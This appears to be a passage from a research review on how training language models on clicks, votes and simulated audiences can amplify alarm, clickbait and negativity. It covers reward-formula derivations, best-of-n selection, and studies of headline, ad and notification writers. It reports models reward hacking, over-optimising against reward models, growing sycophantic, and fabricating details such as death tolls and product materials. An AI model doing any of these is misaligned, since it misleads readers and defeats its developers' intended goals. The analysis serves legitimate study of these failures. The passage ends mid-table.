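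Agents outside the laboratory behave differently. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) analysed 2.9 million of its posts and 1.5 million comments in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*. Negative posts received 1.54 comments on average, compared with 0.43 for neutral posts and 0.38 for positive ones. So a system that learned from the number of comments would favour negative posts even if no human used the site.

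Of the agents' replies to negative content, 30% were negative, compared with 20% when the researchers shuffled the replies at random. Neutral replies were no more common than chance would predict, at 53% before shuffling and 54% after. This looks more like mild contagion than calming, although the researchers conclude that the agents neutralise negativity because more of the replies were neutral than negative.

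Moltbook is also a poor guide to how models behave by default. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that 1% of the agents produced 76% of the activity in Moltbook's first weeks, so a few busy agents could explain much of the extra attention to negative posts. They also found that what agents wrote depended mainly on their instructions, their identity files and whatever other text was in their context.

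Fear was the most common emotion in the sample, at 43% of all emotional posts and comments, but some of the distress was about the agents' own existence and wasn't a warning to others. According to *MoltNet* (2026), the agents expressed anger and similar emotions less than people on Reddit did, and argued less in the comments.

### News summaries

Most people probably encounter AI retellings of the news as summaries. Older models changed the tone in both directions. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), between 7% and 9% of summaries of news interviews made a neutral source sound negative, and roughly as many made a negative source sound neutral. Summaries of product reviews mostly lost positive tone.

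The best evidence on recent products comes from *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026). The study compared 13,777 American political news articles with summaries of them by the AI features in Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser.

| Tone | Articles with it whose summaries had less | Articles without it whose summaries had some |
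|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 35% | 9% |
| Anger | 56% | 2% |
| Fear | 21% | 12% |

The browsers softened the news overall, but they softened fear the least. The two percentages for fear are closer than the article counts because more than three-quarters of the articles expressed some fear to begin with. The average browser wrote less fearful summaries of about 2,270 articles and added fear to about 360 that had expressed none.

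Even those numbers are uncertain, because the model that labelled fear agreed with human readers only 74% of the time, the lowest agreement for any tone or bias in the study. Random labelling mistakes would create apparent changes in both directions, so they are less likely to explain the overall drop from 78% of articles expressing fear to between 65% and 72% of summaries, depending on the browser.

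A model's summary can be calmer than the original article and still slant it more than a journalist's summary would. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared summaries by 27 models with human-written ones and found that the models' summaries often did more to steer the reader's interpretation through what they emphasised or left out. The rates were especially high for science and public health, which include many stories about risk, but steering can reassure readers as well as alarm them.

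### Misleading summaries without false sentences

Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that expressed no fear, though all three browsers' summaries of them did. The models had usually reduced a long discussion to a few blunt claims and weakened the hedges, and had rarely invented anything. In one case only the order changed. The article began by reporting that a fire was under control, while the summaries began with the fire breaking out. Negative summaries of neutral articles similarly kept the criticism but dropped most of the context that softened it.

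The town's water tests show how far this can go. Suppose an article makes six points:

- Two of sixty taps had too much lead.
- Lead can harm children's development.
- The other fifty-eight taps were under the limit.
- Water from the treatment works was clean.
- Both failures were in houses with old lead pipes.
- The company will retest both houses within a week.

A model could summarise the article as "Tests have found lead above the legal limit in the town's tap water. Lead can harm children's development." Both sentences are true, but the summary keeps the article's two worrying points and omits all four that limited the danger. A parent who reads it could reasonably conclude that her own tap is probably unsafe.

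The summary is also quite calm, with no exclamation marks, frightened residents or questions about what your family is drinking. Software that measures tone might therefore score it as less fearful than an article that quoted a worried mother. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which facts survived, whereas Xia and colleagues measured how the text sounded, which may be why ChatGPT seemed to favour danger in 2023 while the browsers of 2026 seemed to soften it. A model can keep mainly the dangers in a story and still soften its wording.

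Ordinary accuracy checks won't detect omitted facts either. Xia and colleagues checked each sentence of a summary against the article and found support for 83% of the sentences. The two sentences about lead would score 100% by that method, because it checks only what the summary includes. To find omissions, someone has to go through the facts in the article and check whether the summary includes them.

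## How optimisation enlarges a small preference

On Upworthy, an extra negative word raised clicks by only 2.3%, but training on those clicks can make a model much more negative. If one kind of headline does slightly better than another, a model trained hard enough to maximise clicks will write that kind almost every time.

### Reward and the penalty for moving

Meta trained its ad writer to raise the average reward, minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the reference model. If we ignore the extra term for length, the best possible result has an exact formula, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Training has to choose a probability $\pi(y)$ for each output $y$ so as to maximise

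$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

while the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one output to another can't improve the total. The benefit of a little extra probability must therefore be the same for every output:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) = \text{constant}$$

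Rearranging this and taking exponentials gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

The new probability of an output is its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists have long known this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) proposes treating the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. On this reading, a small β makes weak evidence count as if it were strong.

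If every alarming output earns a reward Δ higher than the rest, training multiplies the odds of an alarming output by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$.

Suppose the news site's model writes alarming headlines 10% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 9, and that they get 2.3% more clicks (borrowing Upworthy's figure for one negative word). If the reward is the logarithm of the click-through rate, Δ is ln 1.023, or about 0.0227. The result depends on β:

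| β | Odds multiplied by | Alarming share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 9.7 | 52% |
| 0.005 | 94 | 91% |

The readers are the same in every row, and their preference is slight. If the site showed both kinds of headline equally often, the alarming ones would get 50.6% of the clicks.

The result also depends on how common alarming headlines were before training. If only one headline in a million was alarming, multiplying the odds by 94 would raise that to about one in 10,600.

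Developers use values of β this small, though mostly for other tasks. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that researchers have reduced β from 0.04 to 0.001, or dropped the penalty entirely, on tasks where a program can check the answers. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, starts β at 0.005 and lowers it to zero in stages.

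But the effect of these values depends on the scale of the reward, because only the ratio Δ/β matters. If the site rewarded the click-through rate itself instead of its logarithm, Δ would be about 0.0003, and training with β = 0.005 would raise the alarming share only from 10% to 10.6%.

The formula also describes where training would end up if it worked perfectly and ran for long enough. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, note that a β of 0.001 effectively leaves a single solution. In the headline example, only about one headline in 800 million would not be alarming, a proportion no real training run is likely to reach. The penalty pulls the logarithm of the odds back in proportion to how far it has moved, as *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows for a model with two classes of output. When the penalty is weak, the endpoint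 is far from where training began, and a short run will stop well before reaching it.

Small shifts can accumulate over repeated training. Suppose developers train in rounds and use the model from each round as the reference for the next. At the optimum, $k$ such rounds are equivalent to one round with the penalty divided by $k$, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Ten apparently cautious rounds at β = 0.1 would therefore take the alarming share to 52%, and twenty would take it to 91%. Meta's chatbots were trained with a milder version of this method, which used their running average as the reference.

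Some methods make the size of the preference almost irrelevant. *DAPO* (2025) has no KL penalty, and it divides rewards by their spread within each group of outputs for the same prompt. If the headlines in a group differed only in how alarming they were, a reward difference of 0.02 would train the model towards alarm as strongly as a difference of 2.

### Picking winners

A system can also enlarge a preference without changing the model that writes the text. In best-of-$n$ selection, the model writes $n$ candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose 10% of the model's headlines are alarming and the reward model always scores an alarming headline above the others. With eight candidates, the probability that none is alarming is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the system selects an alarming headline 57% of the time.

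*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the general formula for the chance of selecting an output $y$:

$$F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

Here $F(y)$ is the chance that a random candidate scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the chance that it scores lower than $y$. For the alarming headlines as a group, $F$ is 1 and $F^-$ is 0.9, which again gives 1 − 0.9⁸.

If developers then train the next model on the winners, as Meta did with its chatbots, the effect compounds. A model that copied the winners perfectly would start the second round at 57% alarming and finish it at 99.9%.

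This result depends mostly on the assumption that alarming headlines always win. Real headlines differ in many other ways that affect their scores. If the scores follow a bell curve and alarm raises the average by only a fifth of a standard deviation, picking the highest-scoring of eight headlines raises the alarming share from 10% to about 13%.

Majority voting can turn a slight preference into a near-certain win. If 20 people compare an alarming headline with a calm one, and each independently prefers the alarming one with probability 0.55, the alarming headline wins the majority vote about 67% of the time, with ties split evenly. With 100 people it wins 84% of the time, and with 1,000 it almost never loses.

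This matters if the reward model is trained only on the winner of each vote. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 55% preference corresponds to a lead of 0.20 points and a 67% preference to one of 0.71. With β = 0.5, the smaller lead would raise the alarming share from 10% to 14%, and the larger one to 32%. Developers can avoid the problem by training on the individual votes, which show that nearly half the people disagreed.

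Click tests can have the same problem. If the site shows each headline to 10,000 readers, a headline with a true advantage of 2.3% over Upworthy's average click-through rate will win about 58% of the time. With a million readers each, it will win about 97% of the time. Meta's ad writer learned from pairs labelled this way. So a company with more data could get a reward model that greatly overstates how strongly readers prefer one headline to another.

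Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) encountered a version of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They always marked the higher-scoring output as preferred, however small the difference, and then had to rescale the resulting reward models using graded labels.

### The reward sets the direction

The mathematics is the same whether the reward favours good news or bad. While Paul Christiano was at OpenAI, his team accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever text the model received, it steered the story towards a wedding party. The transitions usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

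Christiano suspected that the reward model measured sentiment poorly and was more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding would then get the highest score however the story began, according to *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such cases by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026). This account is second-hand, and *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the blog post that first reported it, notes that the team tried only prompts from fiction. Still, it illustrates how a reward for cheerfulness can produce writing as lopsided as we might fear from a reward for alarm.

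A more careful test comes from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) asked models questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions.

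They then used best-of-$n$ selection on both groups of questions. Selecting from more candidates made the chosen response more likely to agree with the user where agreement scored higher, and less likely where correction scored higher. The procedure was the same for both groups, so the difference came from the rewards.

The 2.3% figure for headlines is also for negative words, not alarm. If alarm lowered the odds of a click by 0.7%, as a higher fear score did on Upworthy, training with β = 0.005 would cut the alarming share from 10% to 2.7%. This is only an illustration, because the word list measured fear poorly, but it means we can't predict from the evidence on negative words whether training would raise or lower the alarming share.

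A site could also find that alarming headlines score worse on average in its tests and still end up with a model that writes mostly alarming ones. Suppose nine in ten alarming headlines score 0.1 points below a calm one, and the tenth scores 0.5 points above it. Alarming headlines then score 0.04 points lower on average. With β = 1, training slightly reduces their share, from 10% to 9.8%. With β = 0.1, it raises their share to 63%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few high-scoring ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible in general.

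### Surface cues

A reward model may learn to favour a surface cue that often accompanies alarm, such as the word "your", instead of alarm itself.

Reward models can be sensitive to very small changes in an answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. A token is a word or fragment of text that a model handles as a unit. One reward model gave "LOVE" 4.56 points and "love" 4.34. By the earlier formula, training at β = 0.1 would make "LOVE" about nine times as likely as "love" if both answers had been equally common beforehand.

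Across the ten models, common tokens also tended to score too highly. The models distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones, but this pattern reversed when the question was worded negatively. So whether a reward model favours good or bad news may depend on the question's wording.

Suppose the reward model scores the water headlines only on a surface cue, the word "your", and not on alarm. Suppose also that training multiplies the odds of a headline containing "your" by ten. The reference model often uses the word in alarming headlines, as in "is your family drinking it?", but also in harmless ones such as "Your guide to the water tests".

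| Headline | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming, with "your" | 8% | 30.5% |
| Alarming, without "your" | 2% | 0.8% |
| Not alarming, with "your" | 10% | 38.2% |
| Not alarming, without "your" | 80% | 30.5% |

The share of alarming headlines more than triples, from 10% to 31%, even though the reward does not favour alarm itself. Anyone who measured only that share would probably conclude that it did. Among headlines containing "your", the alarming proportion is still 44%, and more training could never push the overall share above that. If the reward favoured alarm itself, the share could approach 100%.

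The cue may also stop working when the model overuses it. Readers might have clicked because they were worried about their families, and putting "your" into a headline about a parking scheme won't reproduce that worry. The reward model will still give the headline a high score. Gao and colleagues similarly found that the score from a learned reward model kept rising after the score from their stand-in for human judges had begun to fall.

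Keeping the model close to its reference doesn't necessarily solve this. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model. With these methods, small models and models held closer to their reference relied more on simple features such as length, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

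### What limits the growth

The most obvious way to limit this effect is a stronger penalty. Without a penalty, maximising the average reward will eventually favour alarm completely if alarm has any consistent advantage, however small. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that maximising reward creates this pressure and the penalty only opposes it. But the penalty also opposes useful changes, so a site that wants clearer headlines can't just set β as high as possible. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it didn't improve the results for a given amount of change from the original model.

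Noise can help, at least by making a faint preference hard to detect. If each comparison shows only which of two headlines got a click, a 50.6% preference needs about 31,000 comparisons to be two standard errors above chance. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than guessing, even with no random errors in the labels.

Errors in the finished reward model are a less reliable limit on the alarming share. In best-of-$n$ selection, some candidates win because the reward model has overrated them, so alarm has less effect on the result. But if the errors are equally large for alarming and calm headlines, they cancel out of the formula for a fixed β. The alarming share then grows as much as it would without the errors, and the site also gets worse headlines.

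There is also a limit to how much real improvement a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the gain in what people actually prefer grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the first limit by only about 41%. A developer who lets the model move much further than the data can support risks training it on the reward model's mistakes. This caps how much readers can gain, but it doesn't cap how alarming the headlines can become.

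Audiences may also tire of alarming headlines. Suppose the click advantage of these headlines shrinks steadily as they become more common, and disappears once they make up 40% of all headlines. With β = 0.005, their share would settle at about 29% instead of 91%, but only if the site keeps updating the reward with new clicks. A reward model trained once on last year's tests would not account for how common alarming headlines had become, and their share would still reach 91%.

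Developers can act more directly by changing the reward. In the simple two-class example, subtracting 0.0227 from the reward for all alarming headlines would cancel their advantage and hold their share at 10%. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest such correction for the general case. The correction requires a reliable detector of alarming claims, though, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. It should apply only to excess alarm, so the site can still warn people of real dangers.

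An accuracy term in the reward might do this if it measures the right thing. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* reports that training worked without a KL penalty when the reward compared short answers with correct ones. News seldom comes with a correct answer to compare against. If the accuracy term checks only whether each sentence is true, text that alarms readers by leaving out facts will keep its full advantage in clicks.

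## Language models trained on audience response

Several teams have trained language models on real or simulated audience responses to text, and some have examined what the models then wrote. The most striking change appears in *From What Works to Why It Works*, where Wang, Sudhir and Zhou report that standard fine-tuning on Upworthy's headline tests raised the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%.

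### Headlines trained on clicks

The reward came from clicks by Upworthy's visitors. The researchers took headlines that the site had tested on the same story and used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a model to favour the ones with more clicks. The share of headlines containing "shocking" rose from about one in 140 to almost one in two.

The odds of a headline containing the word rose 110-fold, but readers needn't have liked it 110 times as much. By the formula for the effect of training on odds, with β = 0.1, a lead of 0.47 points is enough to produce that increase. A headline with such a lead would win about 62% of its comparisons. (Wang and colleagues may have used a different β.)

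Some of the winning headlines the model learned from probably won by chance. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026), a talk about the same research, gives the example of two headlines about the death penalty. One mentioned the cost of an execution and got 19 clicks from 3,017 displays. The other mentioned innocent people being executed and got 26 clicks from 2,974. Sudhir attributes the 38% difference in click-through rate to framing, but if the headlines were equally attractive, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

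Sudhir reports that clickbait phrases in general became 10 to 25 times as common, while the model overused a few favourite words and dropped many rare ones. *RELATE* (2026), which describes a system that learns to write advertisements from predicted sales and other customer actions, also reports that models often settle on a small set of high-scoring phrases. The system's designers therefore reduce the reward whenever an advertisement contains an overused phrase. Such a penalty would stop a headline-writing model from using "shocking" in every other headline, but the model could alternate between "terrifying" and "horrifying" instead.

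An older study, *Clickbait?* (2019), deliberately trained a model to write sensational headlines. It used reinforcement learning with a sensationalism score as the reward, and the resulting headlines were significantly more sensational than those of a model trained without that score. Fine-tuning the model on sensational headlines instead made its output less fluent and less sensational. The experiment shows that a model can learn sensationalism when rewarded for it, but not that it would learn it from readers' behaviour. The Upworthy result is more informative because the reward was for clicks and the sensational wording was a side effect.

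Sensational wording can appear without alarm, as in the good-news headline "The shocking tip a stranger left this waitress". Adding "shocking" to a story about two contaminated taps would probably exaggerate the danger, but we can't tell from the overall count how many of the trained model's headlines were about dangers.

### How well models predict clicks

A model can learn from clicks only as far as the text predicts them, and early attempts to predict Upworthy's winning headlines went badly. In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) used 17,681 of the site's headline tests. The tests had 4.4 headlines on average, so guessing would be right at least 23% of the time. GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing, and GPT-4 picked the winner about 38% of the time. Their best model, a version of Llama 3 they trained on the clicks, managed 46.9%.

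Even a perfect judge of headlines would get many of these tests wrong, because the average headline received only about 48 clicks, so chance often decided which of two similarly appealing headlines got more.

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, reduced this problem by taking the most clearly different pair of headlines from each test. They trained a Qwen model with eight billion parameters on the clicks from earlier tests, and it chose the winner in 86.5% of 2,892 later pairs. When they just asked the same model which headline it would click on, it was right only 53.7% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model, was right 72.1% of the time, also without training.

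Jung and An trained the model in four ways. The resulting versions picked the best of all the headlines in a test 43% to 47% of the time, so even the best version did only about as well as the best model from 2024. So a model trained on clicks can recognise large differences between headlines quite reliably, but not small ones. Training one also takes little computing power, as each of their main runs took less than 80 minutes on a single Apple computer.

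Intuition can be badly wrong about which headline will get more clicks. In one of their pairs, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click-through rate of 1.20%, while a headline for the same article that named Batman, mentioned post-traumatic stress disorder and ended with "What gives?" had a rate of 0.27%. Both the untrained Qwen model and Opus chose the Batman headline.

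The question mark may have been part of the reason. Across all the pairs, headlines with question marks tended to lose, but the untrained Qwen model tended to choose them. Opus predicted that questions would do worse, but underestimated by how much. A news site that asked a language model for an attention-grabbing headline might therefore get "is your family drinking it?", while a model trained on Upworthy's clicks might learn to write "Your family could be drinking lead", which would be at least as alarming.

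Clicks can also reward precision. Jung and An cite a study by Peters and colleagues, which found that headlines with numerals got 5.2% more clicks in the Upworthy tests after adjusting for other features. Numerals might help a measured headline such as "Two of 60 taps exceed lead limit", but they might also help a more alarming one such as "60,000 people at risk from lead in water".

The choice of signal also matters, because some signals are harder to predict than others. A model trained on past behaviour and shown only the captions of two short videos could predict which one a user would watch for longer 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who rewarded captions for predicted watch time would therefore be training mostly on noise. For likes per view, the trained model was right 72% of the time from titles and categories, and 79% when it also received descriptions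 of video frames.

Jung and An suggest that a model like theirs could supply the reward for training a writer, but they haven't tested this. Ye and colleagues propose using a model's predictions as the starting point for a live test that gradually shows more readers the headlines that do well. In simulations with Upworthy's data, this got 8% to 9% more clicks than an ordinary test when there were few readers, and 4% to 5% more when there were many. The live test could also detect a preference for alarming headlines that the model had failed to predict.

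### Advertisements and notifications

The largest live test of a model trained this way took place at Meta, which had trained an ad-writing model on Facebook users' past clicks. From February to April 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either this model or an older one trained to imitate curated ads. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations over the ten weeks. Those with the new model had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, but given the reported p-value of 0.03, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%.

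These advertisers also created 18.5% more variations, perhaps because they liked the suggestions better. Advertisers chose the final wording, so the click-through rate reflects their choices as well as the model's suggestions. A company selling burglar alarms might welcome a frightening suggestion that a bookshop would probably reject.

The analysis focused on clicks, views and the number of ads and variations, which wouldn't show whether the tone changed. The higher click-through rate could have come from clearer offers, shorter sentences or frightening claims. So the test is good evidence that training on clicks works in a real product, but it provides very little evidence about whether such training makes ads more alarming.

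*PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes notifications for Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. One model writes several notifications for a video in different styles, such as suspenseful, emotional or practical. A second model, trained on tests of different notifications for the same video, picks the one most likely to get clicks. Kuaishou chose not to train the writing model directly on clicks. Where the system replaced notifications, clicks rose by 14%.

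Bie and colleagues also tried DPO and reinforcement learning, but decided against using them for now. Users were much more likely to click on notifications that mentioned a pop idol or a specific number, and a model trained on clicks could learn to add those details whether or not they were in the video. The researchers call the resulting fabrications unacceptable but don't say how often they occurred.

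Training the writer on past notifications hardly changed the proportion of its replacements that were suspenseful or emotional. Suspenseful replacements rose from 6% to 11.8% of all videos, and emotional ones from 5.6% to 10.8%, but the system was also replacing 83% of notifications instead of 44%. As a share of the replacements, suspense went from 13.6% to 14.2% and emotion from 12.7% to 13.0%. Practical notifications gained the most, from 4% to 11%.

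A prototype called Walter learns from social media posts instead. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) collected Bluesky posts that linked to news articles and counted their likes, reposts and replies. They gave reposts the most weight and likes the least. To adjust for audience size, they subtracted each user's average for recent posts from the post's score.

A post that the model has only just written has no likes, so Walter gives it a score based on similar old ones:

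$$R(y) = \max_{y'} \big[\text{similarity}(y, y') \times \text{success}(y')\big]$$

Here $y$ is the new post, $y'$ is any old post in the collection, and success runs from 0 to 1. Suppose one calm post about the water tests had a success score of 0.5 and one alarming post had 1. A new calm post with a similarity of 0.9 to the old calm post and 0.4 to the alarming one would score 0.45. A new alarming post with a similarity of 0.8 to the old alarming one would score at least 0.8.

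Because the formula takes the maximum instead of an average, a single viral post can determine the reward for a whole topic. If that post were alarming, the model would learn to imitate it even if most alarming posts had failed. Krishnan and Evans did not observe this possible outcome. They report better posts and more stable training, but leave a comprehensive evaluation to future work.

### False claims

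The most widely quoted results on falsehood come from simulated audiences. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news articles. The model wrote two versions of each text. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 people with different biographies, each of whom commented on both versions and chose one.

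The researchers trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept only the version that most of the simulated people preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written beforehand, and trained the model to produce more text like it. The second method, text feedback, did the same and also trained the model to predict what all 20 people had said about the two versions. The idea is that a comment such as "I like that it mentions the battery" is more informative than a vote.

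Both methods usually made the models more persuasive to the simulated audience. For example, after training with text feedback, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with the original model's posts. GPT-4o then judged the text for five kinds of harm. The table shows how often it found each before training and after text feedback.

| Type of harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
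|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

The well-known 188.6% increase in disinformation refers to Qwen's social media posts. The test used 1,024 articles, so the number of posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to about 49. With the same training, Llama's count fell from about 80 to about 57.

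El and Zou average the relative changes in disinformation for both models and both training methods, and get an increase of 71%. This average gives a lot of weight to Qwen because it started from a very low rate. If we average the rates instead, disinformation rose from 4.7% to 5.2% of posts, an increase of 11%. The 14% increase in deceptive marketing in the paper's abstract amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024.

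The audience's choices probably also did not cause all of Qwen's increase. Rejection fine-tuning keeps one post from each pair. Even if the simulated people always chose a false post over a true one, the share of false posts among those kept would at most double, to 3.3%. After this training, Qwen's rate was 4.0%. The rest of the increase could be chance, or fine-tuning might make a model write more false posts whatever the audience prefers. Training another copy of Qwen on randomly picked posts would help separate these explanations.

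The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. In a second version, they gave GPT-4o-mini each person's age, sex, education, income and type of area instead of a biography. Disinformation in social media posts then rose by 77% for Qwen with text feedback but fell in the other three combinations of model and method. Populism and misrepresentation rose in all four combinations with both kinds of audience, so those results are more reliable.

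Real people took part in only one test of performance. They compared Llama's sales pitches from before and after training with text feedback, and chose the later version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. El and Zou did not run this check on the campaign statements or social media posts. They acknowledge that real users know things about the world and might punish a model for making things up.

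In one example, a news article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. The original model's post gave no figures. After rejection fine-tuning, the post correctly gave the toll as "at least 78", and after text feedback it gave the toll as 80. A sales pitch for a watch case changed in a similar way. The original didn't mention the material, the second version praised its "high-quality materials", and the third described it as silicone, although the product description didn't say so.

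An audience preference for specific details would explain both examples. If an audience likes numbers and materials, training will reward the model for including them, and a model that doesn't have the right ones may invent them. Bie and colleagues feared the same thing at Kuaishou. If this explanation is right, the model could just as easily invent a reassuring detail, such as a repair date for the water pipes, as a frightening one.

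The bombing example also shows why accuracy and alarm need separate scores. Changing 78 deaths to 80 makes the post false but hardly more frightening. Adding the correct death toll probably caused most of the increase in alarm, but the article reported that number, so including it didn't necessarily exaggerate the danger.

Scott and Roberts (2026) based the reward in *KARMA* on votes from real people on the forum site Reddit. They trained a reward model to predict whether a comment's score would be at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to, and its predictions were right 71% of the time. They used this model to train six language models from the Falcon, Llama and Pythia families, training one copy of each on ordinary chatbot conversations and another on Reddit threads.

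All six models that trained on ordinary conversations scored worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Of the models that trained on Reddit threads, three got worse and three got better, which contradicts Scott and Roberts's conclusion that factual accuracy declined in every condition. Scores on a test of general knowledge barely fell, so lost knowledge alone doesn't explain the lower TruthfulQA scores. The models that got worse may have learned to repeat popular misconceptions because these get votes, but ruling out other side effects of training would require a comparison with models trained on a meaningless reward.

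The results for toxicity were more encouraging. After training on ordinary conversations, five of the six models produced less toxic text, even though the reward came from Reddit. Training on Reddit threads raised toxicity in three models and lowered it in three. So the same reward can have different effects depending on what the model is writing about, and rewarding popularity doesn't necessarily make a model hostile.

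### Rewarding engagement without clickbait

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues give the model explanations of why headlines work while training it on which ones won. A language model looks at small batches of winning and losing headlines and proposes explanations, for example that readers like headlines that point to a gap in their knowledge, have a clear protagonist or include details relevant to them. The researchers test whether each explanation improves the headlines a model writes across the training data, search for the best combination, and include it in the model's instructions during fine-tuning.

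They describe the explanations as limiting the direction in which a model moves, while β limits only how far it moves. If the model is already told that curiosity attracts readers, it may be able to raise curiosity in different ways for different stories, instead of learning that "shocking" works everywhere.

Human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines 38% of the time and those from standard fine-tuning 31.5% of the time. They favoured neither in the remaining cases, so when they had a preference, they chose the new method about 55% of the time. The new method also reduced clickbait and exaggeration and kept a wider vocabulary, although the researchers hadn't targeted any of these directly. Penalising clickbait directly didn't improve all the measures at once.

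The evaluators said which headlines they preferred, but they might click on different ones. A reader may find the word "shocking" tiresome and still click on a headline that uses it. A publisher that cares only about clicks might therefore still choose standard fine-tuning.

A model could also learn to be negative from the explanations. *Words That Work* describes a separate project that used over 32,000 headline tests to generate hypotheses about what attracts readers, then tested some of them on new data. Describing physical reactions increased engagement, while focusing on positive aspects of human behaviour reduced it. If the instructions included the finding about positive behaviour, a model might learn to leave out the neighbours who delivered bottled water to the two affected houses. Its headline could then give a gloomier picture than the article, even without clickbait clichés.

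Another approach steers the language model as it writes, without changing its training. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, use two smaller models to adjust the probability of each possible next word. One lowers the probability of words that would lead to clickbait, and the other raises the probability of words that would make the headline engaging by acceptable means. An editor can adjust the influence of each smaller model.

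Their definition of clickbait comes close to excess alarm. It includes stirring up fear, outrage or excitement "disproportionate to the facts", but not drawing attention to emotions that the facts support. Under that definition, a frightening headline about contaminated taps could be acceptable if fifty-eight taps were contaminated, but would be clickbait if only two were.

The model that scores clickbait can't make this distinction, though, because it was trained only on headlines, without the articles. It would give "Lead in our water" the same score whether two taps had failed or fifty-eight. A strict setting might therefore weaken justified warnings along with exaggerated ones.

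Its training examples are also artificial. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to turn neutral Reuters headlines into clickbait using particular techniques. When asked to provoke disproportionate concern or alarm about a Swiss vote on broadcasting fees, it wrote "What remains hidden about Switzerland's public broadcaster fee debate", which is mysterious but not very frightening. If many of the examples are like this, the scoring model will learn to detect mystery better than alarm.

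### Alarm

None of these projects was designed to measure whether training made a model's text more alarming than its source. For each study that trained a model to write, the table shows who or what supplied the reward and what the researchers mainly examined afterwards.

| Study | Source of the reward | What the model wrote | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Clicks by Upworthy's visitors | Headlines | Clickbait, exaggeration, vocabulary, evaluators' preferences |
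| *Clickbait?* | A sensationalism score | Headlines | Sensationalism, fluency |
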